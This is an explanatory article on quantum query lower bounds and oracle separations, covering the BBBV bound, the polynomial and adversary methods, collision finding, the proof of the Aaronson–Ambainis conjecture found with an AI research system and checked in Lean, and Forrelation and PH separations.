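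Current guidance reflects the difference between this threat and the one from Shor's algorithm. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the public-key methods that Shor's algorithm would break. These methods are used for digital signatures and for key establishment, in which two parties agree on a secret key. In the report's 2024 draft, NIST said it did not expect to need to replace its symmetric standards as part of this change. The US National Security Agency is more cautious, and its 2022 rules for national security systems require 256-bit AES keys. Grover's algorithm would need about 2¹²⁸ rounds to find such a key, which is about the number of guesses a classical attacker would need to try every 128-bit key.

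All this advice assumes that an attacker can do no better than treat the cipher as a black box. The BBBV bound does not rule out faster attacks that exploit a weakness in AES itself. In the black-box setting, Bennett and colleagues showed that a quantum computer needs exponentially many steps to invert a random permutation that is easy to compute forwards. Their bound was only on the order of N^(1/3), which they suspected was too low, and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis later raised it to √N.

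### Queries, hardware and structure

Counting only queries is safe when choosing a key length, because a real attack can only take more work than the count suggests. But that extra work may cancel the speedup for anyone hoping to use Grover's algorithm. Suppose that error correction and slower hardware make each quantum round take a million times as long as a classical look-up. Quantum search is then faster only for lists of more than about 2.5 trillion items, and adding classical processors can raise that threshold. In August 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that large-scale error-corrected quantum computing was "still in the future".

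Grover's algorithm will also probably be less useful for searching databases than his paper's title suggests. The paper's example is a phone book in random order, but reading N names into memory takes N steps, far more than the search itself. Grover noted that the algorithm would be easier to build if the computer calculated each entry when needed instead of retrieving it. Testing keys and checking formulas work this way.

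A larger gap in the bound is that it does not cover algorithms that use a problem's structure. Bennett and colleagues also stated their result in terms of complexity classes. If all machines are given the same random oracle, then with probability 1 some NP problems take a quantum computer at least about 2^(n/2) steps. They stressed that this does not rule out a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for every problem in NP. It shows that such an algorithm would have to use the problem's structure, as Shor's does. Finding a factor of an n-bit number by Grover search takes up to about 2^(n/4) rounds, while Shor's algorithm takes polynomial time.

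Classical algorithms can beat plain Grover search when they use a problem's structure. In 1999 Uwe Schöning described a random walk for satisfiability formulas in which each clause has at most three variables. It starts from a random assignment, repeatedly picks a false clause, and flips one of its variables. For a formula with n variables, this takes about (4/3)ⁿ steps, compared with 2^(n/2) for Grover's algorithm. With 100 variables, the random walk takes about 3 × 10¹² steps and Grover's algorithm about 10¹⁵. Applying Grover's technique to the random walk can reduce this to about 2 million repetitions, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

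Shor did not think theorists should rule out a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems, and the BBBV bound does not rule one out. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, November 2026) notes that the evidence against such an algorithm is mostly that decades of searching have not produced one.

### If quantum mechanics were nonlinear

The mathematics of the bound is settled, but applying it to physical machines assumes that quantum mechanics is exactly right. Step 4 of the hybrid argument requires every operation to preserve the distance between states, and a nonlinear operation could increase that distance. Abrams and Lloyd showed that if quantum mechanics were nonlinear, quantum computers could solve NP-complete and #P problems in polynomial time (*Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*).

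Their simplest method makes one query on all 2ⁿ inputs in superposition, then uses Hadamard gates and a measurement to collect the result in a single qubit. If no input is a solution, that qubit is exactly 0. If one input is a solution, the qubit differs from 0 by an amplitude of about 1/2ⁿ, which is far too small for a measurement to detect. If a nonlinear gate doubled small differences each time it acted, about 128 applications would make the two cases easy to tell apart for n = 128.

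This method requires exponentially precise gates, so Abrams and Lloyd also designed one that tolerates small errors, at least in a nonlinear theory proposed by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Each pass of the second method doubles the number of branches that carry the answer "yes", and after n passes every branch carries it. A variant counts the solutions, which would solve every problem in #P.

Other changes to the theory would weaken the bound but not remove it. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics include hidden variables, which have definite values even when nobody measures them. Aaronson found that a computer with access to the whole history of such a variable could search N items in about N^(1/3) queries, which is faster than Grover's algorithm but still exponential for NP-complete problems.

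Experiments have confirmed the linearity of quantum mechanics to high accuracy. Most nonlinear versions would also allow faster-than-light signals, according to work by Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski described in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005). Abrams and Lloyd believed that quantum mechanics is very probably exactly linear, and offered their result as further evidence. Their argument will persuade only readers who already doubt that any physical machine can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, so the experiments are the better reason to trust the bound.

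## Why large quantum speedups need structured inputs

Shor's algorithm needs exponentially fewer look-ups than any known classical method, but it works only on memories whose contents repeat. Grover's algorithm works on any memory, but it reduces the number of look-ups only to about the square root. In the 1990s theorists began to suspect that every exponential speedup in the query model depends on a promise that very few inputs satisfy. They soon proved that no exponential speedup is possible for problems defined on every possible input. The corresponding proof for yes-or-no questions about random inputs came in November 2026.

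### Acceptance probabilities as polynomials

*Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* (Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, 1998) introduced a way to prove limits on quantum algorithms with little more than school algebra. Suppose the memory holds the bits x₁ to x_N. A query multiplies the amplitude at address i by 1 − 2xᵢ, which reverses its sign if xᵢ is 1. The gates between queries only add amplitudes together in fixed proportions. Each amplitude therefore starts as a constant and rises in degree by at most 1 per query, so after T queries it is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most T. The probability of answering yes is a sum of squared amplitudes, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 2T.

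The one-query test for whether two bits differ, described above for Deutsch's machine, is a simple example. The amplitude of the answer "different" is x₂ − x₁, and its square is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, because a bit equals its own square. This polynomial has degree 2, as expected, and equals 1 exactly when the bits differ.

Parity extends the question to N bits and asks whether the number of 1s is odd. The polynomial gives a short proof that quantum computers barely help:

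1. Let p be the algorithm's probability of answering "odd". It is at most 1/3 when the number of 1s is even and at least 2/3 when it is odd.
2. Average p over all inputs with exactly k ones. The result, q(k), is a polynomial in the single variable k, and its degree is no higher than that of p.
3. As k goes from 0 to N, q(k) jumps back and forth across 1/2 at every step, so it takes the value 1/2 at least N times.
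4. A polynomial that does this without being constant has degree at least N. Therefore 2T ≥ N, and the algorithm needs at least N/2 queries.

A quantum algorithm needs 500 queries to find whether 1,000 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. It can do this by splitting the bits into pairs and using one query for each pair. A classical algorithm needs all 1,000 look-ups, since a single unread bit could make the total odd or even.

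Low-degree polynomials also cannot change quickly, which gives a second proof of the limit on search. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, derive a version of this fact from the Markov brothers' nineteenth-century inequality. If a polynomial of degree d stays between 0 and 1 on all inputs, then flipping each bit of an input in turn, and restoring it before flipping the next, produces changes that add up to at most 2d². When the memory is empty, flipping any of the N bits must raise the probability of answering "found" by at least 1/3. With T queries the degree is at most 2T, so N/3 ≤ 2(2T)², and T is at least √(N/24), or 210 queries for 1,048,576 items.

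### Problems without a promise

A total function has a correct answer for every input. Beals and colleagues proved that for such functions, a classical algorithm never needs more queries than about the sixth power of the number a quantum algorithm needs. Their proof uses certificates, which are sets of memory positions whose contents settle the answer. If the question is whether the memory contains a 1, the position of any 1 is a certificate for yes, while a certificate for no has to include every position.

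A function that can be computed with few quantum queries has small certificates. The search argument also works for blocks of bits. If an input has b separate blocks, and flipping all the bits in any one of them changes the answer, then b is at most 24T². If we choose as many such blocks as possible and make each as small as possible, their bits together form a certificate, because if the answer could still change with those bits fixed, the flipped bits would form another block. Ignoring constants, each block has at most T² bits, so the certificate has at most T⁴ bits.

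A classical algorithm can then proceed in rounds. In each round it picks a possible yes-certificate that agrees with everything read so far, and reads all its positions. Every yes-certificate must contradict every no-certificate in at least one position, since otherwise an input could contain both, and its answer would be both yes and no. Each round therefore reads at least one new position of any no-certificate that the input may contain, so about T⁴ rounds are enough to determine the answer. This simple count gives T⁸ look-ups, which Beals and colleagues reduced to T⁶ by bounding the number of rounds more carefully.

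One step of the argument fails when a promise restricts the inputs. An input that contains both certificates may then lie outside the promise, where any answer is allowed, so the certificates need not contradict each other. This leaves room for Shor's exponential speedup.

The theorem has held up, and the exponents have moved closer together. In *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem*, Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) lowered the sixth power to a fourth, using a theorem Hao Huang had proved the year before. For classical algorithms that use no random bits, the fourth power is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

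Aaronson, Ben-David and Kothari showed in *Separations in query complexity using cheat sheets* (2015) that a total function can have a quantum speedup of power 2.5. Most researchers had thought that Grover's quadratic speedup was the largest possible without a promise. The construction starts from a promise problem with a large speedup and adds a section to the memory, called the cheat sheet, that can hold a proof that the promise is satisfied. The answer is yes only if the right part of the cheat sheet holds a valid proof, so the new function has an answer for every input. A quantum computer can check the proof quickly with Grover's algorithm. *Towards Optimal Separations between Quantum and Randomized Query Complexities* (2019) supplied a better promise problem, and *An Optimal Separation of Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (2020) and *k-Forrelation Optimally Separates Quantum and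 Classical Query Complexity* (2020) both reached a nearly cubic gap. The table shows the progress for classical algorithms that may use random bits, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Year | Look-ups that some total function needs | Look-ups that are enough for every total function |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | T² | T⁶ |
| 2015 | T^2.5 | T⁶ |
| 2019 | T^2.67 | T⁶ |
| 2020 | T³ | T⁴ |

Theorists conjecture that the cubic gap is the largest possible, but certificates will not be enough to prove it. In September 2026, two papers constructed functions whose certificates need about T⁴ positions: *Randomized query complexity can beat certificate complexity* (Ben-David and Kothari, 2026) and *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (Ambainis, Iraids and Kokainis, 2026). For quantum algorithms that must never err, the largest known gap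 is nearly quadratic. Ye (2026) obtained it in *Separations Between Randomized and Exact Quantum Query Complexity for Boolean Functions*, and another group did so by a different method.

### Finding collisions

Some promises allow only a modest speedup. In the collision problem, the memory holds N numbers that are either all different or each appear exactly twice. In the second case, a classical algorithm that looks up random entries will probably find a repeat after about √N lookups, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

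In 1997 Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp found a quantum algorithm that takes about N^(1/3) queries. It reads and stores N^(1/3) entries, then uses Grover's algorithm to search the rest for a partner of any stored entry. With N^(1/3) partners among N entries, the search takes about √(N/N^(1/3)) = N^(1/3) queries. For a trillion entries, this reduces the number of queries from a million to about ten thousand.

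For five years nobody could rule out a quantum algorithm that needed only a constant number of queries. The hybrid argument fails here because changing a memory in which every number is different into one in which each number appears twice means changing half the entries, and the algorithm may be querying those entries much of the time. In 2002 Aaronson proved that any quantum algorithm needs at least about N^(1/5) queries. His proof averages the algorithm's acceptance probability over random memories in which every number appears k times, and treats that average as a polynomial in k. Yaoyun Shi soon raised the bound to N^(1/3), which matches the number of queries the known algorithm uses.

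Cryptographers rely on this bound when they use hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers only the fingerprint, so an attacker who finds two files with the same fingerprint can get a harmless file signed and attach the signature to the other. With 256-bit fingerprints, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ classical attempts or 2⁸⁵ quantum queries, and the quantum algorithm must also store about 2⁸⁵ fingerprints. Shi's bound implies that no quantum attack does substantially better if it treats the hash function as a black box. Lengthening the fingerprint to 384 bits raises the quantum figure to 2¹²⁸. As with ciphers, an attack could still exploit a flaw in a particular hash function.

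Aaronson points out in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that period-finding is a special case of finding collisions, in which each number in memory repeats in a regular pattern. The two problems are about equally hard for classical computers, but a quantum computer is exponentially faster only when the pattern is there. Ambainis later proved more generally that if a problem stays the same when someone shuffles the memory and renames the values in it, its quantum and classical query counts are polynomially related, even if the problem comes with a promise.

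### The adversary method

The 2005 survey *Lower Bounds on Quantum Query Complexity* describes two basic ways to prove such limits, the polynomial method and the adversary method. Ambainis introduced the adversary method in 2000, building on the hybrid argument. It gives weights to many pairs of inputs that require different answers, then limits how much a single query can help to tell the weighted pairs apart. By 2011 Ben Reichardt and others had proved that a strengthened version is tight, meaning that for every function the best adversary bound equals the number of queries the best quantum algorithm needs, up to a constant factor. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare quantum with classical query counts. Ambainis showed that ordinary polynomials do not always give the right number of queries, but *Optimal inequalities for completely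 bounded polynomials* (Escudero Gutiérrez, Saucedo and Palazuelos, 2026) describes a refinement that does, which requires the polynomial to stay bounded even when matrices replace the bits.

### A conjecture about influential bits

These results left open the case where a sizeable share of all inputs satisfy the promise. Aaronson began working on this around 1999, prompted by a question from Lance Fortnow and John Rogers about BPP and BQP with a random oracle. He hoped to show that a classical algorithm can simulate any quantum algorithm on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. In 2008 he noticed that this would follow from a statement about polynomials, which became known as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture after he and Ambainis published it.

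Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n bits whose value lies between 0 and 1 on every input. The influence of bit i is the average, over all inputs x, of (p(x) − p(xⁱ))², where xⁱ is x with bit i flipped. Var(p) is the variance of p(x) over all inputs. According to the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least (Var(p)/d)ᶜ, where c is a constant, so the bound does not depend on n.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

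p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01, and bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each. Reading bit 4 alone lowers the variance from 0.0725 to 0.01. If bit 4 is 1, a guess of 0.7 is off by at most 0.2.

A counterexample to the conjecture would need low degree, large variance and only tiny influences. Two other functions show why the conjecture is plausible, since each has only two of these properties. The majority vote of n bits has large variance, and each bit has an influence of at most about 1/√n, but the polynomial has a very high degree. The average of n bits has degree 1 and tiny influences, but its variance is very small.

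The classical imitation of a T-query quantum algorithm works as follows:

1. Write down the polynomial p for the algorithm's probability of answering yes. This may take exponential time but uses no queries.
2. Look up the bit with the largest influence and put its value into p.
3. Repeat until the variance of what remains is small, then give the average of p as the estimate.

The influences of all the bits initially total at most 2T. Each look-up reduces this total, on average, by the influence of the bit it reads. If the conjecture is true, that influence cannot be too small while the variance is large, so the procedure usually stops after polynomially many look-ups.

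Theorists already knew that the conjecture holds for polynomials whose only values are 0 and 1. A quantum algorithm's acceptance probability can also take any value in between, and for polynomials with this wider range, the best known bound shrank exponentially with the degree.

### From a failed proof to a successful one

In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof titled "Quantum Speedups Need Structure". The proof fixed random bits to simplify the polynomial, then repeatedly looked for small groups of bits that together had a large effect. In their version, a classical algorithm needed about T¹⁸ queries. Aaronson worked through the paper, taking some standard facts on trust, and wrote "It's great!" Paata Ivanishvili then found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper.

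In August 2026 Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved that classical algorithms can simulate quantum ones on most inputs when the quantum algorithm makes its queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. A month later, Girish and colleagues still described the full conjecture as a central open problem. They showed that the versions for biased inputs, where each bit is more likely to be 0 than 1, are all equivalent to the original.

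The proof appeared on November 6, 2026. *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how it was found. Turturean chose the problem and built a research system at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas and tested them. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted it. The first version proved the conjecture with the constant c equal to 22, which the system then lowered to 11 and finally to 7.

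The Lean check removes the risk of a flaw like the one in the 2019 attempt, which a careful reader had missed. People have also understood the argument. Blanc and colleagues published a shorter account on November 10. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) released a proof of a few pages the same day, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had spent four months on a similar approach with ChatGPT's help and lacked one inequality, which Turturean's paper supplied.

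### The proof through fractional certificates

The missing inequality concerns fractional certificates, which give each position a weight, whereas an ordinary certificate either includes a position or leaves it out. In a fractional certificate for an input x, the positions where x differs from any other input y must have a total weight of at least the difference between p(x) and p(y). The certificate's size is the sum of all its weights. For a majority vote of 101 bits that are all 1, an ordinary certificate needs 51 positions. A fractional certificate can give each position a weight of 1/51, because changing the outcome means flipping at least 51 bits. Its size is then only about 2.

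The proof has four main steps:

1. Every polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a fractional certificate at each input that costs at most a constant times d². Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had already proved this, and it is the only step that uses the degree.
2. Choose a threshold t and replace p with the yes-or-no function "is p(x) above t?" Dividing the weights at x by the distance between p(x) and t gives a certificate for this new function.
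3. For any yes-or-no function that is not constant, some bit has an influence of at least 4AB. Here A is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, counting no-inputs as zero, and B is the same average with yes-inputs counted as zero.
4. Combine the results for many thresholds to find an influential bit of p itself.

The function "are both bits 1?" illustrates the third step. Its one yes-input has a certificate of size 2, and each of its three no-inputs has one of size 1. So A is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, B is 3/4, and 4AB is 3/8. The actual influence of each bit is 1/2, because flipping it changes the answer exactly when the other bit is 1.

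The averages matter because the certificates from the second step become very large when p(x) is close to t. A few such inputs would make a bound based on the largest size useless, but they barely change an average of 1/size. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar plan in 2023, with an inequality that depended on certificates for only one of the two answers. That inequality is false. For example, when n bits are divided into many small groups and the answer is yes if any group is all 1s, every yes-input has a small certificate, but no bit has much influence. The new inequality correctly allows for small influences here because the no-inputs have large certificates.

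To prove the third step, Blanc and colleagues consider every pair of a yes-input x and a no-input y. For each pair they choose another yes-input z, close to y, such that z and y disagree on any particular bit only as often as that bit's influence permits. Small certificates force z and y to disagree on many bits, so some influence must be large. The hard part is choosing a suitable z for all pairs at once. They start with pairs that differ in every bit and form a matrix with a row and a column for each yes-input. The determinant of this matrix is a sum over all the ways of matching the yes-inputs with one another, each with a plus or minus sign. Many of these terms cancel, and those that remain lead to a matching that meets all the conditions.

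In its final form, Turturean's theorem guarantees a bit with an influence of at least about 0.0025 × Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶. This is very cautious, since it guarantees only about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the four-bit example above, where the true influence is 0.25. The resulting classical imitation needs at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) look-ups to estimate the acceptance probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴ look-ups. Huffstutler and colleagues obtained a much smaller bound for yes-or-no problems, on the order of T⁶/(εδ)², where δ is here the fraction of all inputs that satisfy the promise and ε is the fraction of those on which the classical algorithm may be wrong. Both bounds rule out an exponential speedup in principle, but neither gives a practical way to replace a quantum computer.

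### What the theorem leaves alone

The theorem shows that an exponential saving in queries on a yes-or-no problem requires a promise that few inputs satisfy. Such a promise is not always enough, as the collision problem shows.

After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the proof rules out only a kind of speedup that researchers already expected not to exist. The proof does not affect Shor's algorithm, because periodic memories are extremely rare among all possible memories. Simulations of physics and chemistry generally do not use a black box.

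Even on random inputs, the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described a search problem with an exponential quantum speedup relative to a random oracle. The task is to find a codeword of a certain error-correcting code such that the oracle returns 1 for every symbol in it. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly. A classical algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find one, because changing one symbol of a codeword means changing many others. The quantum algorithm first prepares, one symbol at a time, a superposition of all strings whose symbols pass the test. It then uses Fourier transforms and the code's error correction to turn this into a superposition of codewords that pass.

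The classical imitation cannot reproduce this. It could estimate the chance that any single bit of the quantum computer's output is 1, but there are many valid codewords, and each bit may be 1 in about half of them. Choosing each bit separately would mix pieces of different codewords and almost never produce a valid answer.

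## Oracle separations and what they say about the real world

The exponential speedups that the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem does not rule out need rare, highly structured inputs, which theorists have often built as oracles. *A Note on Oracle Separations for BQP* (Chen, 2016) describes the usual method, which starts from a problem that takes few quantum look-ups but many classical ones. For each polynomial-time classical program in turn, the theorist picks an input length that no earlier program could reach and fills in the oracle at that length so that the program fails. There is always a way to do this, because the program makes too few look-ups to answer correctly for every possible oracle. A single quantum algorithm still answers correctly at every length.

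### From an artificial problem to factoring

Bernstein and Vazirani built the first oracle that separates BPP from BQP in the work that defined BQP. Its basic component is a box with a secret string s of n bits. Given a string x, the box outputs whether the number of positions where both x and s have a 1 is odd or even. Each classical look-up reveals one bit, so finding s takes n look-ups. A quantum algorithm needs only one look-up, using the same steps as for constant and balanced memories, and its final measurement gives s.

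Bernstein and Vazirani then nested these boxes, so that a program has to find the secret of an inner box to get one answer from an outer box. Each extra level multiplies the classical look-ups by n and the quantum ones by 2, because the quantum program runs the inner computation forwards and then backwards to erase its scratch work. With log₂ n levels, a classical program needs about n^(log₂ n) look-ups and a quantum program needs about n. For n = 64, that is about 69 billion against 64.

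In 1994 the computer scientist Daniel Simon found a simpler problem with an exponential gap. The memory has an entry for every string of n bits, and each value appears at exactly two addresses. The two addresses always differ in the same positions, which are the positions of the 1s in a secret string s. The task is to find s. With three bits and s = 110, the memory could look like this:

| Address | Partner | Value at both |
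|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | A |
| 001 | 111 | B |
| 010 | 100 | C |
| 011 | 101 | D |

Simon's algorithm works as follows:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of three qubits, so that all eight addresses have the same amplitude. Then make one query, which writes the value beside each address.
2. Measure the value. If the result is C, the address qubits are left in an equal superposition of 010 and 100.
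3. Apply the three Hadamard gates again. The amplitude of each string z is now the sum of one contribution from 010 and one from 100, each of them +1/4 or −1/4. The two cancel if the first and second bits of z differ. This leaves 000, 001, 110 and 111, with probability 1/4 each.
4. Measure z, and repeat the whole procedure.

Every result shares an even number of 1s with s. Suppose two runs give 001 and 111. The first implies that the third bit of s is 0, and the second then implies that the other two bits are equal. Since s is not 000, it must be 110. Measuring the address right after step 2 would be useless, because the next run would probably produce a different pair. The second set of Hadamard gates solves this problem, since the choice of pair affects only the signs of the remaining amplitudes.

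For an n-bit secret, about n runs of the quantum algorithm are enough. A classical algorithm has to find two addresses with the same value or rule out the other secrets. Each pair of look-ups that doesn't match rules out at most one secret, so k look-ups without a match rule out at most k(k − 1)/2 of the 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities. Four well-chosen look-ups always settle the three-bit case. For n = 100, a trillion look-ups have at most a 1 in 2.5 million chance of finding a match, and about 2⁵⁰ are needed for a good chance.

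Shor adapted this algorithm later that year. The values in Simon's problem repeat when certain bits of the address flip, whereas in Shor's they repeat when a fixed number r, the period, is added to the address. Shor therefore replaced the second set of Hadamard gates with the Fourier transform, which picks out regular spacings. To factor 21, for example, the computer can prepare a superposition of the exponents x from 0 to 511 and compute the remainder of 2ˣ after division by 21. The remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and then 1 again, so r is 6, though the computer has not yet found it. If it measures the remainder and gets 8, only the exponents 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 507 remain in the superposition.

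After the Fourier transform, a measurement probably gives a whole number close to a multiple of 512/6, or about 85.3. Suppose it gives 427. The fraction 427/512 is about 0.834, and the closest fraction with a denominator below 21 is 5/6, so the period is 6. The factors then follow as they did for 15. Since 2⁶ − 1 = (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 × 9, we find the largest factor 21 shares with 7, which is 7, and the largest it shares with 9, which is 3. Some runs give a fraction such as 1/3, whose denominator is only a divisor of the period, and the computer then tries again.

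The computer finds each remainder without a black box, by multiplying together some of the numbers 2¹, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on, and keeping only the remainder after each multiplication. Nine multiplications are enough for exponents up to 511, and about 4,096 are enough for the exponents needed to factor a 2,048-bit number. Estimates of how many qubits this takes have changed a great deal.

The quantum algorithm works on actual numbers as well as on the oracle, but the proof that classical computers are slow applies only to the oracle. A classical computer that treated the remainders as a black box would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ look-ups to find the period for a 2,048-bit number. The best known classical factoring methods use other facts about whole numbers instead of looking for the period, and by standard estimates would take about 2¹¹² steps. Using those facts saves a great many steps, though 2¹¹²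 is still far out of reach.

### Forrelation and the polynomial hierarchy

Factoring is in NP, because the factors themselves are a short proof, so it cannot show that quantum computers can solve problems outside the polynomial hierarchy (PH). If P equalled NP, all of PH would equal P, and a classical computer could factor quickly too. Any remaining quantum advantage on yes-or-no problems would then have to come from problems outside PH. In *BQP and the Polynomial Hierarchy*, Aaronson (2009) noted that there was no formal evidence that quantum computers could efficiently solve any such problem, and proposed a candidate now known as Forrelation.

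The input consists of two black-box functions, f and g, which assign +1 or −1 to each of N = 2ⁿ addresses. Either all the values are independent coin tosses, or g is strongly correlated with the Fourier transform of f. The task is to decide which. In a small example, the addresses are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the values of f are +1, +1, +1 and −1. The Fourier transform at an address y is the sum of the four values f(x), with the sign reversed wherever x and y have an odd number of 1s in common, divided by √4. This gives +1, +1, +1 and −1 again. If g has these same values, the products of g and the transform at each address average 1. If g is +1, −1, +1 and +1, they average 0.

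A quantum computer can produce this average as an amplitude. It applies Hadamard gates to all its address qubits, queries f, applies the gates again, queries g, and applies the gates a third time. The amplitude of the all-zeros result then equals the average. In the example, a measurement gives all zeros with probability 1 for the first g and 0 for the second. For large random inputs, Aaronson calculated that this probability is 1/N on average if f and g are independent and more than 0.07 if they are "forrelated". A variant needs only one query.

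A classical algorithm learns almost nothing from a few look-ups. Aaronson showed that k look-ups can shift the odds between the two cases by at most about k²/√N, which is about one part in a billion for n = 100 and a thousand look-ups. He and Ambainis later proved that a randomized classical algorithm needs about 2^(n/2)/n look-ups, or about 10¹³ for n = 100.

PH machines are harder to rule out, since they can also use "there exists" and "for all". Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser had found a way to deal with them in the early 1980s, which Hamm, Meijer and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Oracle Separations for ℝPH*. Replacing each "there exists" with an OR gate and each "for all" with an AND gate turns the machine into a circuit with a constant number of layers, whose inputs are all the values in the oracle. If no such circuit of moderate size can solve a problem, there is an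 oracle relative to which that problem is outside PH. Parity is an example, but it is also hard for quantum computers, which need N/2 queries. Forrelation was a candidate for a problem that is hard for the circuits but not for quantum computers.

Aaronson could prove a version of the result for problems with many acceptable answers. Given n random functions, the task is to name an address for each where its Fourier transform is unusually large. A typical value has size about 1. At a randomly chosen address, the size is at least 1 about 32% of the time and at least 2 about 5% of the time. The quantum algorithm is more likely to pick addresses with large values, which raises these rates to 80% and 26%. No PH machine, even with random bits, can match these rates closely enough to solve the problem.

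For yes-or-no problems, Aaronson relied on a new conjecture. In 1990 Nathan Linial and Noam Nisan had conjectured that constant-depth circuits cannot distinguish random bits from bits that look perfectly random in every small group, and Mark Braverman had just proved it. Forrelated bits look only almost random in small groups, so Aaronson conjectured that the same holds for all bits that look almost random in this way. *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (Aaronson, 2011) showed that his conjecture is false for circuits with three or more layers. The counterexample used other distributions, so Forrelation itself could still be outside PH.

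Chen later found a mistake in the 2009 paper's proofs of two other oracle separations, each placing BQP outside a different complexity class. One proof had treated an average of ratios as a ratio of averages. Both separations are true, and Chen proved them with different constructions.

### Raz and Tal's proof

In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that a variant of Forrelation is outside PH. Their proof describes both the circuit and the quantum algorithm by polynomials in the values of f and g. In a forrelated input, each value on its own is a fair coin toss, so terms with a single value average to zero. Forrelated inputs first differ from random ones in the terms with two values, where the product f(x)g(y) has an average of about 1/√N in size instead of 0.

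The quantum algorithm's polynomial has a term for each of the N² pairs, with a coefficient of about 1/N^(3/2) and the right sign. These coefficients add up to about √N. Multiplying that sum by 1/√N gives a difference the algorithm can detect. Tal had already proved that in the polynomial of a constant-depth circuit of moderate size, the pairs' coefficients add up to at most some power of log N. Their effect is therefore close to 1/√N, which is exponentially small in n.

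Terms with more than two values might still have helped the circuit. Raz and Tal ruled this out by generating the forrelated input through a random walk with many tiny steps. In each step, only the two-value terms matter. After each step, what remains of the circuit behaves like an average of other constant-depth circuits, so the same bound applies again. The correlation between f and g is weaker in their version of the problem, by a factor of about n. Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer write in *The Acrobatics of BQP* (2021) that this raises the number of quantum queries from one to about n.

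The theorem can also be stated without an oracle, by treating the N values as an ordinary input. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot solve Forrelation, but a quantum computer that can look up any part of the input in superposition solves it in a number of steps polynomial in log N. Neither result depends on an unproven assumption. However, constant-depth circuits are very weak, and an ordinary computer can solve the problem in about N log N steps by calculating the Fourier transform.

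Other researchers soon used the result as a tool. Aaronson and colleagues used forrelated functions to hide information that quantum computers can read but PH machines cannot. They built an oracle relative to which P equals NP while BQP is powerful enough to solve every problem in #P. Hamm and colleagues asked whether a machine that computes with exact real numbers could guess a quantum computer's amplitudes. They used Raz and Tal's circuit bound to construct an oracle for which it can't, even with several alternations of "there exists" and "for all". *Oracle Separation between Noisy Quantum Polynomial Time and the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Chia, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) extended the separation to constant-depth quantum circuits with some noise and no error correction. The proof assumes that the error rate shrinks roughly as (log n)/n and that errors occur only before the query.

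### When oracles mislead

The best-known reason to distrust oracle separations comes from interactive proofs. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful prover can prove a yes answer to a classical computer with random bits by answering its questions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with polynomial memory. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that the two classes are equal, although they differ relative to some oracles. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues showed that they differ even relative to a random oracle.

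Shamir's proof starts from a logical formula and turns it into a polynomial, replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x. The checker can then ask for the polynomial's values at points such as x = 5, which have no logical meaning. A black box answers only for strings of 0s and 1s, so the method fails. The same thing can happen with quantum classes. Every BQP problem has an interactive proof, because BQP is contained in PSPACE, but Goldin, Lombardi and Morimae (2026), in *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications*, mention a recent oracle relative to which some BQP problems have none.

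In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill suggested that two classes which differ relative to a random oracle also differ without one. This "random oracle hypothesis" is false in general. Counterexamples appeared within a few years, the most natural being IP and PSPACE. Hamm and colleagues add that a result for a random oracle is less impressive than it sounds, because the infinitely many oracles it holds for all share the same typical properties and so amount to a single example.

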